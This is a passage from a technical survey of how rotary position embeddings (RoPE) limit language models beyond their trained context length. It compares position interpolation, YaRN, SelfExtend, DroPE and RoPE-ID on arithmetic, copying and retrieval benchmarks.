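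The comparison isn't fair, because Chen and colleagues trained their models for 1,000 steps after rescaling, while the arithmetic test used a model with no further training. The perplexities they measured before that training are a better match. With frozen weights and s = 4, LLaMA's perplexity on books was 16.10, so its average log loss was 0.8 higher than the original model's at its trained length. In the arithmetic test, s = 4 raised the log loss by about 2.0.

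Position interpolation still harms arithmetic more than language modeling, by a factor of about 2.5, though the two tests used different models and different texts. But language modeling with frozen weights also degrades, and at larger scale factors it degrades just as badly. In Zhu and colleagues' test with 2,048 tokens of context, s = 8 without training raised LLaMA's log loss on government reports by 2.2. Arithmetic and language therefore seem to differ in degree, with arithmetic reaching a given level of damage at a smaller s.

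A few hundred steps of training repaired most of the damage to language modeling. A natural next experiment is to train Llama 2 for the same number of steps on ordinary long text, with position interpolation in place, and then repeat the arithmetic test. If accuracy recovered without any arithmetic in the training data, the model would only have needed to adapt to more closely spaced positions. If it didn't, uniform interpolation may be removing detail that the attention heads can't easily recover.

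### Blurred inputs or a missing skill

The model failed at arithmetic on long texts even after the remapping, but this is not evidence against intact mechanisms. The first column of the table shows that the skill is in the weights and that the remapping prevents the model from using it. Within the first 2,048 tokens, every distance is well inside the trained range. The original model has a perplexity of 2.09 there, so it can do many of these sums. Position interpolation raises the perplexity to 5.26 or 18.37 without changing any weights, and setting s back to 1 would restore the original score.

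The later columns support this reading. With interpolation, perplexity is slightly lower late in the text than at the start, perhaps because the model has seen more worked examples by then. Perplexity should rise with position if length caused part of the failure. Almost all of the damage is already present at the start, where the text is still too short for length to be the cause.

The task also requires no long-range computation. A problem with two five-digit numbers takes about 25 tokens, which contain everything needed for the answer. A model that solves a problem at position 1,000 needs the same computation at position 10,000. Its failure without remapping resembles the case Chen and colleagues describe, in which a model past its trained length can't use evidence only 100 tokens away.

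Interpolation could do this damage by making heads attend to tokens too far back. To add two numbers, a model has to match each digit with the digit in the same place in the other number, and an error of one position gives the wrong sum. With s = 4, a head that normally attends to the matching digit six tokens back would tend to shift its attention to 24 tokens back, which is usually in the previous problem. Nobody examined the heads in this test, so this explanation is inferred from the geometry of the rescaled positions and the pattern of errors.

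The test was meant to show whether the model can do arithmetic late in a long text. Position interpolation is one way to reach that length, and it crowds positions together as a side effect. Because the model lacks the separate skill of doing arithmetic with crowded positions, the interpolated scores are only a loose lower bound on the arithmetic its weights can do late in a long text.

### Remappings that keep local distances

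If blurring is the problem, a remapping that leaves short distances unchanged would fix it. This can be tested with SelfExtend, which keeps exact distances for the nearest tokens (1,024 of them in the tests on Llama 2), so every digit in a problem would have its normal distance from every other. The model's perplexity should then stay near 2 throughout a text of 16,384 tokens, unless the model depends heavily on earlier problems as examples.

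YaRN should also do much better than position interpolation. With a trained length of 4,096, it leaves pairs 0 to 20 unchanged. These pairs have wavelengths of up to 112 tokens, several times the length of a problem. YaRN changes the slower pairs, but they rotate only modestly within 25 tokens. It also sharpens attention, and that effect on arithmetic is harder to predict.

LongRoPE searches for a separate scale factor for each pair of dimensions. In principle, it could find the best compromise for arithmetic if the search used arithmetic texts. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) compares LongRoPE with YaRN and position interpolation.

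The closest experimental evidence comes from retrieval. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) tested YaRN on RULER's synthetic tasks, using models with a default length of 4,000 tokens. YaRN performed well at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and caused no major loss in performance at 4,000. The researchers gave YaRN the final length of each text in advance, and they stopped at four times the trained length because methods without training generally get worse beyond it. Repeating a hidden number requires some local precision to keep the digits in order, but a model can do this by following the original digits one after another. Addition requires it to line up two separate numbers, so a model that succeeds at retrieval may still fail at addition.

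*Resonance RoPE* includes a test, PosGen, that comes closer in form. Each new token is the sum of a few earlier tokens, modulo a fixed number such as 7. In one version, the sum uses only the last few tokens, so the relevant distances never grow. In the other two, it also includes tokens from the beginning of the sequence or at a varying distance.

PosGen makes every token equally hard to compute. In most tests, later tokens depend on more of the context, so a failure at long lengths could mean either that the tokens have become harder to compute or that their positions are unfamiliar. PosGen rules out the first explanation, as do Wu and colleagues' arithmetic texts, where a problem at the end is no harder than one at the start.

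In the PosGen experiments, however, small transformers trained with YaRN already in place, so the results show how well a network learns a rule with rescaled positions, not whether an existing rule survives rescaling. The decisive test would be to run frozen Llama 2 on Wu and colleagues' texts with YaRN or SelfExtend. A good score with either method would confirm that interpolation had only blurred the inputs, while bad scores with both would cast real doubt on that explanation.

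### Addition with longer numbers

The Llama 2 test used longer text but kept the numbers short. Lengthening the numbers is a different problem because it also lengthens the computation. In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on mostly six-digit numbers and tested them on numbers of up to 60 digits.

A transformer with RoPE added six-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and ten-digit numbers with 0%. Duan and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with an older position encoding, which failed in the same way. They gave this model the simpler task of adding 1 to a 20-digit number. The model writes the lowest digit first, and for each digit of the answer it has to attend to the matching digit of the input. It did this and gave correct digits up to the hundred-thousands place, the sixth from the right, but after that it no longer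 attended to the matching digits.

This differs from LLaMA's collapse past its trained length, where the model can't use even nearby information. The small model applied its procedure correctly to the first six digits of a 20-digit number, then lost track of its position in the number at about the length where its training examples ended. It had learned to locate each of the first six or so digits, but this didn't extend to the next one.

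Duan and colleagues then built the missing rule into the network. They wrote the two numbers with their digits interleaved, so that digits of the same place value stood side by side. They restricted attention to a narrow window that slides along the numbers as the model writes its answer. They also made the positions cyclic, replacing each position i by i mod 3, so that position numbers never exceeded 2 however long the numbers became. They tested addition with and without each part:

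| Accuracy on addition (%) | 6 digits | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window, ordinary positions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window, cyclic positions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Window, no positions | 99.95 | 99.81 | 99.76 | 99.35 |
| Attention pattern extended from short sums | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The second and third rows are the most informative because in both, the window shows the model only the digits it needs. The model still fails at ten digits with ordinary positions but succeeds at 60 with cyclic positions. So unfamiliar position numbers were enough to break the calculation even when the model didn't have to find the right digits. The rule for adding digits and carrying is the same for any number of digits, and the network could learn it from short examples once nothing in its input depended on length.

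The last row comes from a method that needs no hand-built window or interleaving. Duan and colleagues took a model that could already add short numbers, averaged its attention patterns and found that the strong values lay along straight lines. They extended those lines to longer inputs, added the result to the attention scores as a fixed bias, and trained again on the same short sums. This second round took between 1% and 10% as long as the first. The short-number model had therefore learned a pattern that was right for any length but couldn't continue it by itself.

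Every network in the table trained with its window, positions or bias in place, rather than having its positions remapped afterward. The results therefore show that a transformer can learn addition for any length, but not that the RoPE model had already learned it. Duan and colleagues didn't try rescaling RoPE, and Wu and colleagues' theory suggests that uniform rescaling wouldn't have been enough. In a sum of two n-digit numbers with a plus sign between them, matching digits are n + 1 tokens apart, while neighboring digits are always one token apart. Matching digits are therefore 7 tokens apart for six-digit numbers and 13 apart for twelve-digit numbers. Position interpolation with s = 2 turns 13 into 6.5, halfway between the right digit at 7 and its neighbor at 6.

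### Copying and the length of the string

Copying a string combines the same two requirements. A model reads a string of n symbols and a short separator, then has to write the string out again. Each symbol it needs is n places back, plus a constant for the separator. This offset grows with the string, as in the middle-pair task, but the model must pick out exactly the right symbol. Uniform interpolation would bring the offset back into the range seen in training, but would also make neighboring symbols harder to tell apart.

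*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of copying a string. A model can work out its position in the string and copy the symbol at the same position in the original, or it can search the original for the last few symbols it wrote and copy whatever comes next. The second method is easier for attention to learn, but it fails when those symbols occur more than once in the original.

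A single attention layer provably can't copy every string of zeros and ones, even up to length 5, if its position signal depends only on relative distance, as RoPE's does. It would have to select a distance before it had any information about the string's length. Two layers are enough, because the first can locate each token relative to the separators and the second can use that information to find the matching token. A RoPE transformer can therefore represent the correct procedure, at least up to a length limited by the size of its weights, but this doesn't show that training will find it.

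In Wen and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on strings of 1 to 100 symbols copied strings in that range almost perfectly after enough training, but failed on longer ones. The attention maps of a small model with RoPE showed a mixture of the two methods. Some heads attended to the separators, which would help the model keep track of its place, while others matched recent symbols. When the string was longer than 100 symbols, the attention to the separators became patchy and then broke down. Wen and colleagues conclude that this part of the mechanism was a shortcut "tied to the training lengths" and not a general rule for copying.

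The attention maps can't show whether the shortcut itself failed or only its angles were unfamiliar, as with LLaMA past 2,048 tokens. But models with no position encoding, which have no rotation angles, also failed on longer strings. Unfamiliar angles therefore can't be the whole explanation, though they may have added to the failure in the RoPE models.

The best evidence that the learned rule depends on the encoding comes from changing the encoding. Wen and colleagues gave each token two positions, a row and a column, and started a new row at every line break. With the original string on one line and the copy on the next, matching symbols are always in the same column or a fixed number of columns apart, so the offset no longer depends on n. One-layer models with this encoding copied strings more than 1,000 times longer than those in training.

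Larger language models showed the same contrast. Wen and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and then trained them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the share of strings copied without error:

| Position encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows and columns | 100 | 100 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

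Copying a 2,000-token string takes at least 4,000 tokens, nearly twice the pretraining length, so the RoPE model faced both unfamiliar angles and unfamiliar offsets. Applying YaRN or SelfExtend to the same frozen model would help separate their effects. If the score at 2,000 tokens stayed near 27%, the copying rule itself would be the more likely cause.

### Copying failures within the context window

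Copying can also fail where no remapping is needed. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on copying strings made up of two distinct symbols. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, a tiny fraction of the models' context windows. Every model made errors, and accuracy fell as the strings grew, often to well below 50%. Some models ran with step-by-step reasoning reduced or switched off.

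In a further test on three of the models, all the strings were 1,000 symbols long, so length can't explain differences in accuracy. The researchers made each string by repeating a short block of 4 to 10 symbols and then changing some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. Repetition should cause such errors in a model that copies by matching recent symbols.

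In earlier tests, Llama 2 with SelfExtend, which leaves the weights frozen, continued to do well on passkeys of up to 100 digits. This is weaker evidence that precise copying survives remapping than it may seem, because the model could find its place by matching the last three digits. In 100 random digits, a given run of three has only about a 10% chance of appearing a second time, so this method would nearly always find the right place. In 100 random zeros and ones, it would find about 12 other matches for each run of three.

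The passkey results show that frozen weights can still copy by matching, which requires exact distances only between neighboring tokens. They provide little evidence about copying by position. Long binary strings would test that, but only if the unmodified model had first been shown to copy shorter ones, since remapping positions can't restore a procedure the model never learned.

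## Removing RoPE and protecting attention sinks: other explanations of the failure

Position interpolation, YaRN and SelfExtend are all based on the idea that a model fails past its trained length L because the angles of RoPE's slow pairs leave the range that training covered. Researchers at Sakana AI and the University of Oxford instead treat RoPE itself as the obstacle and remove it after pretraining. Researchers at IBM and the University at Albany agree that the angles are outside the trained range, but they trace the damage to the attention sink, the token that absorbs attention that a head doesn't need to place elsewhere.

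### Dropping RoPE after pretraining

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) introduce DroPE in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. They take a model trained with RoPE, remove the rotation from every layer and continue training only on texts of the original length, a phase they call recalibration. To run the model on longer texts, they multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the scale factor s. They tune this multiplier for low perplexity at the target length.

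Training without position encodings from the start gives a worse model. A model with 494 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 23.77 without RoPE and 21.72 with it. Gelberg and colleagues attribute the gap to early training, when token vectors are small random numbers and therefore nearly alike. Without RoPE, all keys then get nearly the same score, attention spreads evenly over the text, and the vectors stay alike in every layer. The researchers prove that a model in this state can develop a preference for particular positions only slowly. If a text repeats one token, attention is uniform whatever the weights are, so training can't improve the queries and keys at all. RoPE avoids this by giving identical tokens different angles.

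The benefit of RoPE persists after RoPE is removed. When RoPE was deleted after 14 billion of the 16 billion training tokens, the model finished at 21.73, practically the same as if it had kept RoPE. Deleting it halfway through training gave 22.42.

### Needle tests against YaRN and other rescaling

Gelberg and colleagues also retrofitted released models. They recalibrated SmolLM-360M, which has a trained length of 2,048 tokens, on 30, 60 or 120 billion tokens (5% to 20% of its pretraining). It regained over 95% of its short-text performance within the first 5 billion. They recalibrated SmolLM-1.7B and Llama 2 7B on 20 billion tokens each. On six short-text benchmarks, both SmolLM models ended slightly above their original averages.

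The table gives needle accuracy for SmolLM-360M. LongRoPE2 is a later version of LongRoPE:

| Method | 2 × L | 4 × L | 8 × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

YaRN's scores are close to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which are the scores a model would get if it found every needle in the last 2,048 tokens and none before them. This supports Gelberg and colleagues' claim that YaRN in effect crops the text, keeping perplexity low while the model doesn't use text beyond its original context window.

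DroPE's lead may have causes besides the missing rotation. The recalibrated model had billions of tokens of extra training, and its attention factor was tuned at the target length. The lead also shrinks on broader tests. Over all of LongBench, SmolLM-360M scored 13.8 with DroPE and 13.1 with YaRN. On questions about single documents, DroPE was slightly behind YaRN for texts of up to 4,000 tokens but led 30.1 to 20.1 for texts of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. On three LongBench tasks, Llama 2 averaged 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 with YaRN.

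The 494-million-parameter model allows a fairer comparison, because all its versions trained on the same number of tokens. One task, at twice the trained length of 1,024 tokens, was to find one number among several by its label. DroPE succeeded 41.6% of the time, NTK-aware scaling 19.4% and YaRN 0.5%. The model that had never used RoPE scored 36.2%, so most of the gain on this task comes from having no rotation at test time. When the task was to find several numbers, that model scored 9.2% and DroPE 28.0%, so DroPE's advantage there comes from pretraining with RoPE.

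*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes using DroPE in the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, before the final phase at a low learning rate.

### Whether rescaling has to fail

Gelberg and colleagues go further and argue that no rescaling can work well without long-text training. Any method must slow the slow pairs by a factor of about s to keep them within their trained angles. Heads that match tokens by content rely on these pairs, so slowing them shifts the heads' attention to distant tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B with YaRN and s = 2, one such head moved much of its attention among the tokens around the needle, while a head that attends by position kept its average pattern.

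This shows that scores change, but not that retrieval must fail. With s = 2, a slow pair at distance 2L has the angle it had at distance L in training, so the head gets a familiar input. Deleting RoPE changes the slow pairs even more, since it sets their angles to zero.

The IBM group's results in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* also count against the argument. A frozen 1-billion-parameter model with YaRN found 99.8% of the simplest needles in texts of 16,000 tokens, four times its trained length. If YaRN had cropped the context to the last 4,000 tokens, the model would have found about a quarter. YaRN evidently crops the context of some models and not others, so the failure can't be inherent to rescaling. Neither paper explains why the models differ.

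### How a model can infer order without position encodings

A language model without RoPE still has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that this is enough to recover positions. Suppose that one head in the first layer gives every token the same score. At position t, each of the t visible tokens then gets a weight of 1/t. If the value is 1 for the token that marks the start of the text and 0 for all others, the head's output is

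1·(1/t) + 0·(1/t) + … + 0·(1/t) = 1/t.

The feed-forward layer can turn 1/t into t. A head in a later layer can then give the token at position t a query that begins (1, −t) and the token at position i a key that begins (i, 1). These coordinates add

1·i + (−t)·1 = −(t − i)

to the score, so it falls with the distance between the tokens, much as it does with ALiBi.

Real models probably don't rely on this construction alone. At position 2,048, one step changes 1/t by only 0.05%, while the 16-bit number format in Gelberg and colleagues' models has a precision of roughly half a percent. If 1/t were stored as a single number, neighboring positions would become indistinguishable after a few hundred tokens. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) describe another source of position information in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. Without position encodings,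 nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones, sometimes even before training. One likely reason is that neighbors average over almost the same earlier tokens.

Models with RoPE also contain position information of this kind. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much a token's absolute position helps to predict attention scores once the distance between tokens is known. They found an effect in Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. When they switched RoPE off in the frozen models, the effect became two to three times as large, and when they removed the causal mask, it fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Recalibration can therefore use some existing position information, but not much, because the effect is small in most heads and nearly all of it occurs in the first 25 tokens.

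### What survives when RoPE goes

Deleting RoPE is an extreme remapping, equivalent to giving every token the same position. It affects some pairs much more than others. In SmolLM-360M, the slowest pair turns by only 16 degrees over 2,048 tokens, so a head that matches content with this pair loses little. The fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token, and a head that uses it to find the previous word loses its signal entirely. One would expect the content-matching heads to survive and the positional heads to need rebuilding, using the causal mask as their new source of order information.

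The perplexities are consistent with this account but don't prove it. A model trained without RoPE for only its last 2 billion tokens did far better than one trained without it for all 16 billion, so much of what it learned with RoPE must have carried over. But the attention matrices hold only about 9% of this model's parameters. The rest, which store much of its knowledge of language, could have survived even if recalibration had rebuilt every head. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that small models trained without position encodings had attention patterns least like those of models with RoPE or absolute encodings. Comparing retrieval heads before and after recalibration would show whether the same heads still copy. So would recalibrating with the attention matrices frozen, as Tokui and colleagues did in their long-text training.

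DroPE is consistent with the intact-mechanism reading but supports only a weak form of it. The recalibrated SmolLM finds needles in texts eight times as long as any it trained on, so training on short texts can produce a search that works over long ones. Because recalibration can change every weight, the result doesn't show that the pretrained weights could already perform that search.

### Collapse without any rotation

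Unfamiliar angles are not the only cause of failure, because a model without RoPE can also fail on long texts. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model without position encodings on texts of 2,048 tokens and compared it with a matching model that used RoPE. On books, the perplexity of the model without RoPE rose from 14.6 at 2,000 tokens to 327 at 4,000, while that of the RoPE model rose from 14.5 to 491. The model without RoPE worked on slightly longer texts, up to about 2,400 tokens, and failed at the length where its attention began to spread over many more tokens.

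Multiplying all attention scores in the model without RoPE by 1.2, without changing its weights, lowered its perplexity at 4,000 tokens to 16.0. Its computation was therefore largely intact too, and diluted attention was disrupting it. In the twin with RoPE, no factor between 0.8 and 1.4 moved the point of collapse, but YaRN kept perplexity at 14.5 at 4,000 tokens and 15.0 at 8,000. Unfamiliar angles and diluted attention are therefore separate problems, and a model with RoPE can have both.

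This also explains why DroPE needs its attention factor. For the 494-million-parameter model, the best factor was 1 + 0.412·ln(s), or 1.29 at twice the trained length, close to the 1.2 that worked for Wang and colleagues. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a theoretical study of a single attention head, predicts that dilution should degrade RoPE models too. Dilution may account for the slow decline of rescaled models, but explaining LLaMA's sudden collapse when its positions are left unchanged also requires the angles.

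### Opposing clusters and the attention sink

*Frayed RoPE* first examines attention within the trained length. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, queries and keys form two tight clusters on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so a typical query and key have a negative dot product.

The first token's key has an unusually small norm, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. The other tokens' scores are negative by default, so the first token gets most of the attention and acts as a sink. When a key is relevant to the query, its score rises to zero or above, which takes attention away from the sink.

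Measurements by Ruscio and colleagues support the view that the sink is a default place for attention. In Qwen2.5, where some heads put over 90% of their attention on the first token, a classifier could not predict a text's topic from that token's vector better than chance. When the researchers moved the start marker to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, a strong sink appeared there, so the sink depends on the token and not just on its position.

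RoPE disturbs this arrangement because it turns every key by a different angle. Once a pair of dimensions has made a full turn, its part of each cluster is a ring centered on the origin, so the two clusters overlap in that pair. The slow pairs cover only part of a circle in training, which keeps the clusters apart up to L, but they keep turning beyond it. *Frayed RoPE* proves that for a perfectly aligned cluster, rotation eventually shrinks the strength of its main direction to between 1/√2 and 1/√d of the original. The proof applies in the limit of very long texts, so it doesn't predict the length at which a model should fail.

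Both measurements change direction or level off differently past the trained length, which is 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two models. The average alignment between queries and keys falls until that length and starts to rise only after it. In Llama 3, the sink's share of attention is stable up to 8,000 tokens and then drops toward zero.

For example, suppose the sink scores 0 and 8,000 other tokens score −10. The sink gets 73% of the attention. If rotation raises just 1% of those tokens to a score of 0, the sink's share falls to about 1%, and the head mixes in 80 irrelevant tokens. Rotation doesn't change the length of a key, so the sink's key stays near the origin. The sink loses attention because other tokens' scores rise.

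The same study compared queries and keys before and after the rotation step in a single run of the model. Before rotation, the clusters stayed mostly the same however long the text was. The learned matrices therefore still produce the usual geometry past L, and the damage occurs in the rotation, which has no learned weights. This is good evidence for the intact-mechanism reading. *Frayed RoPE* also traces the failure to unfamiliar rotation angles, and it adds an explanation of how those angles lead to bad output.

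### The two criteria and the RoPE-ID design

*Frayed RoPE* uses this geometry to derive two conditions for a model to work beyond L. The clusters must stay somewhat separated however long the text becomes, and the separation must reach its minimum within the trained length, so that the model learns to handle that minimum. Position interpolation and YaRN meet both conditions by keeping the slow pairs within the rotations they had in training.

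For new models, the researchers propose RoPE-ID ("in distribution"). It rotates only half of each head's coordinates, and the unrotated half keeps the clusters apart at any length. The rotating pairs have wavelengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens, so with L = 4,096 even the slowest pair completes two turns in training. RoPE-ID also uses YaRN's factor to sharpen attention on longer texts.

The researchers trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens for each design and tested them on RULER. YaRN is the only retrofit in the table, and it uses the frozen weights of the standard RoPE model:

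| Design | 1B, 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 3B, 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fast pairs only | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| RoPE-ID without sharpening | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
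| Standard RoPE with YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |

The second and third designs each meet one of the two conditions and fail on longer texts. RoPE-ID meets both conditions and keeps most of its score. Sharpening accounts for much of its success at 16,000 tokens.

The last two rows matter most for the question of intact mechanisms. YaRN raises the standard 3-billion-parameter model's score from zero to 40.1 at 16,000 tokens without changing its weights. That almost matches RoPE-ID, which was designed for long texts, but the RoPE-ID models were never standard models, so their scores are not evidence of what a standard model's weights contain. On LongBench at that length, RoPE-ID scored 15.8 to YaRN's 14.1 in the smaller size and 17.9 to YaRN's 19.6 in the larger.

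One result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the unseen-angle account. When the slowest pair in the smaller model completed one turn in training instead of two, the model's score at 16,000 tokens fell from 30.8 to 16.1, even though one turn covers every angle. *Frayed RoPE* suggests that a single turn leaves the slow pairs partly in step. It may also matter that the end of a single turn occurs only at distances near L, which are rare in training. With two turns, every angle also occurs at a distance below L/2.

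The researchers also trained the smaller models on longer texts for about 5 billion more tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the standard model with YaRN scored 12.3, RoPE-ID scored 19.8, and RoPE-ID with YaRN-style scaling scored 29.2. RoPE-ID with scaling also scored highest at every shorter length tested, so the two methods probably correct partly different problems.

### Whether losing the sink causes the failure

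The sink's collapse in Llama 3 coincides with the model's failure, but the same overlap of clusters also changes which ordinary tokens score highest, so a head may attend to the wrong token even when the right one is in the context. A direct test would leave Llama 3's positions unchanged at 16,000 tokens and raise only the sink's score until it regained its usual share of attention. If perplexity recovered but needle accuracy didn't, both the sink's collapse and the changed ranking of ordinary tokens would be contributing to the failure.

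The nearest evidence comes from models that hardly use a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models in which a gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The gate can suppress a head's output when it isn't useful, so the head doesn't have to attend to a sink. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. After extension to 128,000 tokens, the models scored 58.8 on RULER with the gate and 31.7 without it, according to the review *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Qiu and colleagues extended the models with YaRN, and suggest that models relying on sinks adapt poorly when RoPE's frequencies change.

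This fits the idea that losing the sink causes much of the damage, since the model that depended on it less also retrieved more. But the gated models were new models, and gating also improved their perplexity and made training more stable, so it may have helped retrieval in other ways. The result does show that a model can do without the sink if its heads have some other way to contribute nothing.

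## Errors that remain after rescaling

None of the methods described so far lets an extended model do everything at 32,000 tokens that it does at 4,000, so none fully restores the model's mechanisms. Perplexity often understates the shortfall.

### Extension methods on the same model and data

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the base models and training texts differ. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, removed most of these differences. They extended Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens in several ways and trained most versions on the same billion tokens, drawn from Fu and colleagues' data. They also tested some methods with frozen weights. The table gives perplexity on books and scores on RULER, where the original model scores 80.9 at 4,000 tokens:

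| Method | Perplexity at 32,000 | RULER at 4,000 | RULER at 16,000 | RULER at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic NTK-aware scaling, frozen | 14.52 | 81.1 | 14.8 | 0.7 |
| SelfExtend, frozen | 6.11 | 65.0 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
| Position interpolation, trained | 5.95 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 57.7 |
| YaRN, trained | 5.93 | 79.1 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| NTK-aware scaling, trained at 32,000 | 5.79 | 86.6 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
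| NTK-aware scaling, trained at 64,000 | 5.93 | 86.6 | 69.6 | 60.0 |

The perplexities of the four trained models are within 3% of each other, but their RULER scores at 32,000 tokens range from 37 to 60. YaRN and the last model in the table have the same perplexity but differ by 23 points in retrieval. The comparison is unfair to YaRN because Lu and colleagues searched for a good scale factor for NTK-aware scaling but kept the original one for YaRN. It still shows that perplexity is a poor predictor of retrieval performance.

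Lu and colleagues find that perplexity generally correlates with performance on long-text tasks, and suspect that earlier reports of disagreement came from uncontrolled comparisons. Much of that correlation comes from methods that do badly on both measures. LongLoRA, for example, which trains with attention limited to blocks of text, had a perplexity of 9.89 and a RULER score of 3.5.

Perplexity can improve while retrieval gets worse. For the NTK-aware model trained at 32,000 tokens, perplexity fell from 6.32 at 4,000 tokens to 5.79 at 32,000, while the RULER score fell by 27 points. The extra distractors in longer texts may explain part of that 27-point drop.

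Some errors come from the extension itself. On the code-completion task with the shortest inputs in LongBench, the original model scored 68.2, and the versions trained with position interpolation, YaRN and NTK-aware scaling scored between 52 and 57. SelfExtend, which leaves the weights frozen and keeps nearby distances exact, scored 68.5.

### Low perplexity without retrieval

*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* proposed extending a model's context by lowering RoPE's base, for example to 500. The slowest-rotating pair of dimensions then completes a turn every 2,850 tokens, so training on 4,096-token texts covers every angle. In *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with this base on 32,000-token texts. Its perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, but the model couldn't retrieve information from texts of only 1,000 tokens.

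To explain this, they compared a key that resembles the query with an unrelated key at the same distance t. If all coordinates vary by the same amount σ, the expected score of the similar key is higher by 2σ²·B(t), where

B(t) = Σ cos(t·θ_j).

At distance zero, B is 64 for a head with 64 pairs. At greater distances, the cosines of the fast pairs are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel, so the similar key's advantage depends on pairs that have barely turned, and a small base leaves few of these. Where B is negative, the unrelated key gets the higher score on average. A model that can't pick out relevant distant tokens can still predict text from nearby ones, much as Mistral did with its sliding window.

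Men and colleagues then calculated the smallest base that keeps B above zero at every distance in the window. It is about 27,000 for a window of 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 and 7.8 million for 128,000. When they trained Llama 2 on 32,000-token texts with various bases, perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy at finding one line in a long list dropped sharply when the base was below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low accuracy.

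One experiment compared two remappings that both keep every angle within the trained range. One raised the base to 5 million, and the other slowed the 20 slowest pairs by a factor of 8 and the rest by less. After training at 32,000 tokens, the model with the raised base found 27% of the lines in 30,000-token texts, while the other found none. Keeping angles within the trained range is therefore not enough for retrieval, even with further training.

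The minimum base is less reliable as a general rule. By this calculation, Llama 2's base of 10,000 is too small even for 2,000 tokens, yet the model scores 81 on RULER at 4,000. Position interpolation to 32,000 tokens only stretches the distances at which B becomes negative, so it also violates the condition. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it still retrieved nearly as well as NTK-aware scaling. These exceptions probably arise because the calculation assumes that all coordinates vary equally. Trained heads rely mostly on slow pairs, which can keep a similar key ahead over longer distances.

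### Errors in current models

Later models have much longer windows but show a similar gap between finding a fact and using it. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. Models with similar results on recall tests differ on its tasks, and performance on state tracking and pattern learning falls significantly as the input grows. *ATLAS* (2026), which compares 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, also finds that strong retrieval doesn't always carry over to practical tasks.

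These results can't show how much of the decline comes from position encoding. The developers of the API models don't publish their encodings, and following a changing situation through a longer text may be harder with any encoding. Post-training can also reduce performance, since in *LEAPS* post-trained models often did worse than their base models.

In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval separately from reasoning in open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They paired each reasoning question with a simpler one that asked only for information needed to answer it, and placed the relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. When the input filled more than half the window, models were no more accurate with passages at the start than with passages in the middle, and sometimes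 less. This fits the evidence from STRING that models handle the longest, rarest distances between tokens poorly.

Reasoning accuracy dropped sharply when the model failed the paired retrieval question. When retrieval succeeded, the passage's position made little difference to reasoning accuracy. Many apparent reasoning errors in these models may therefore be retrieval errors.

### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

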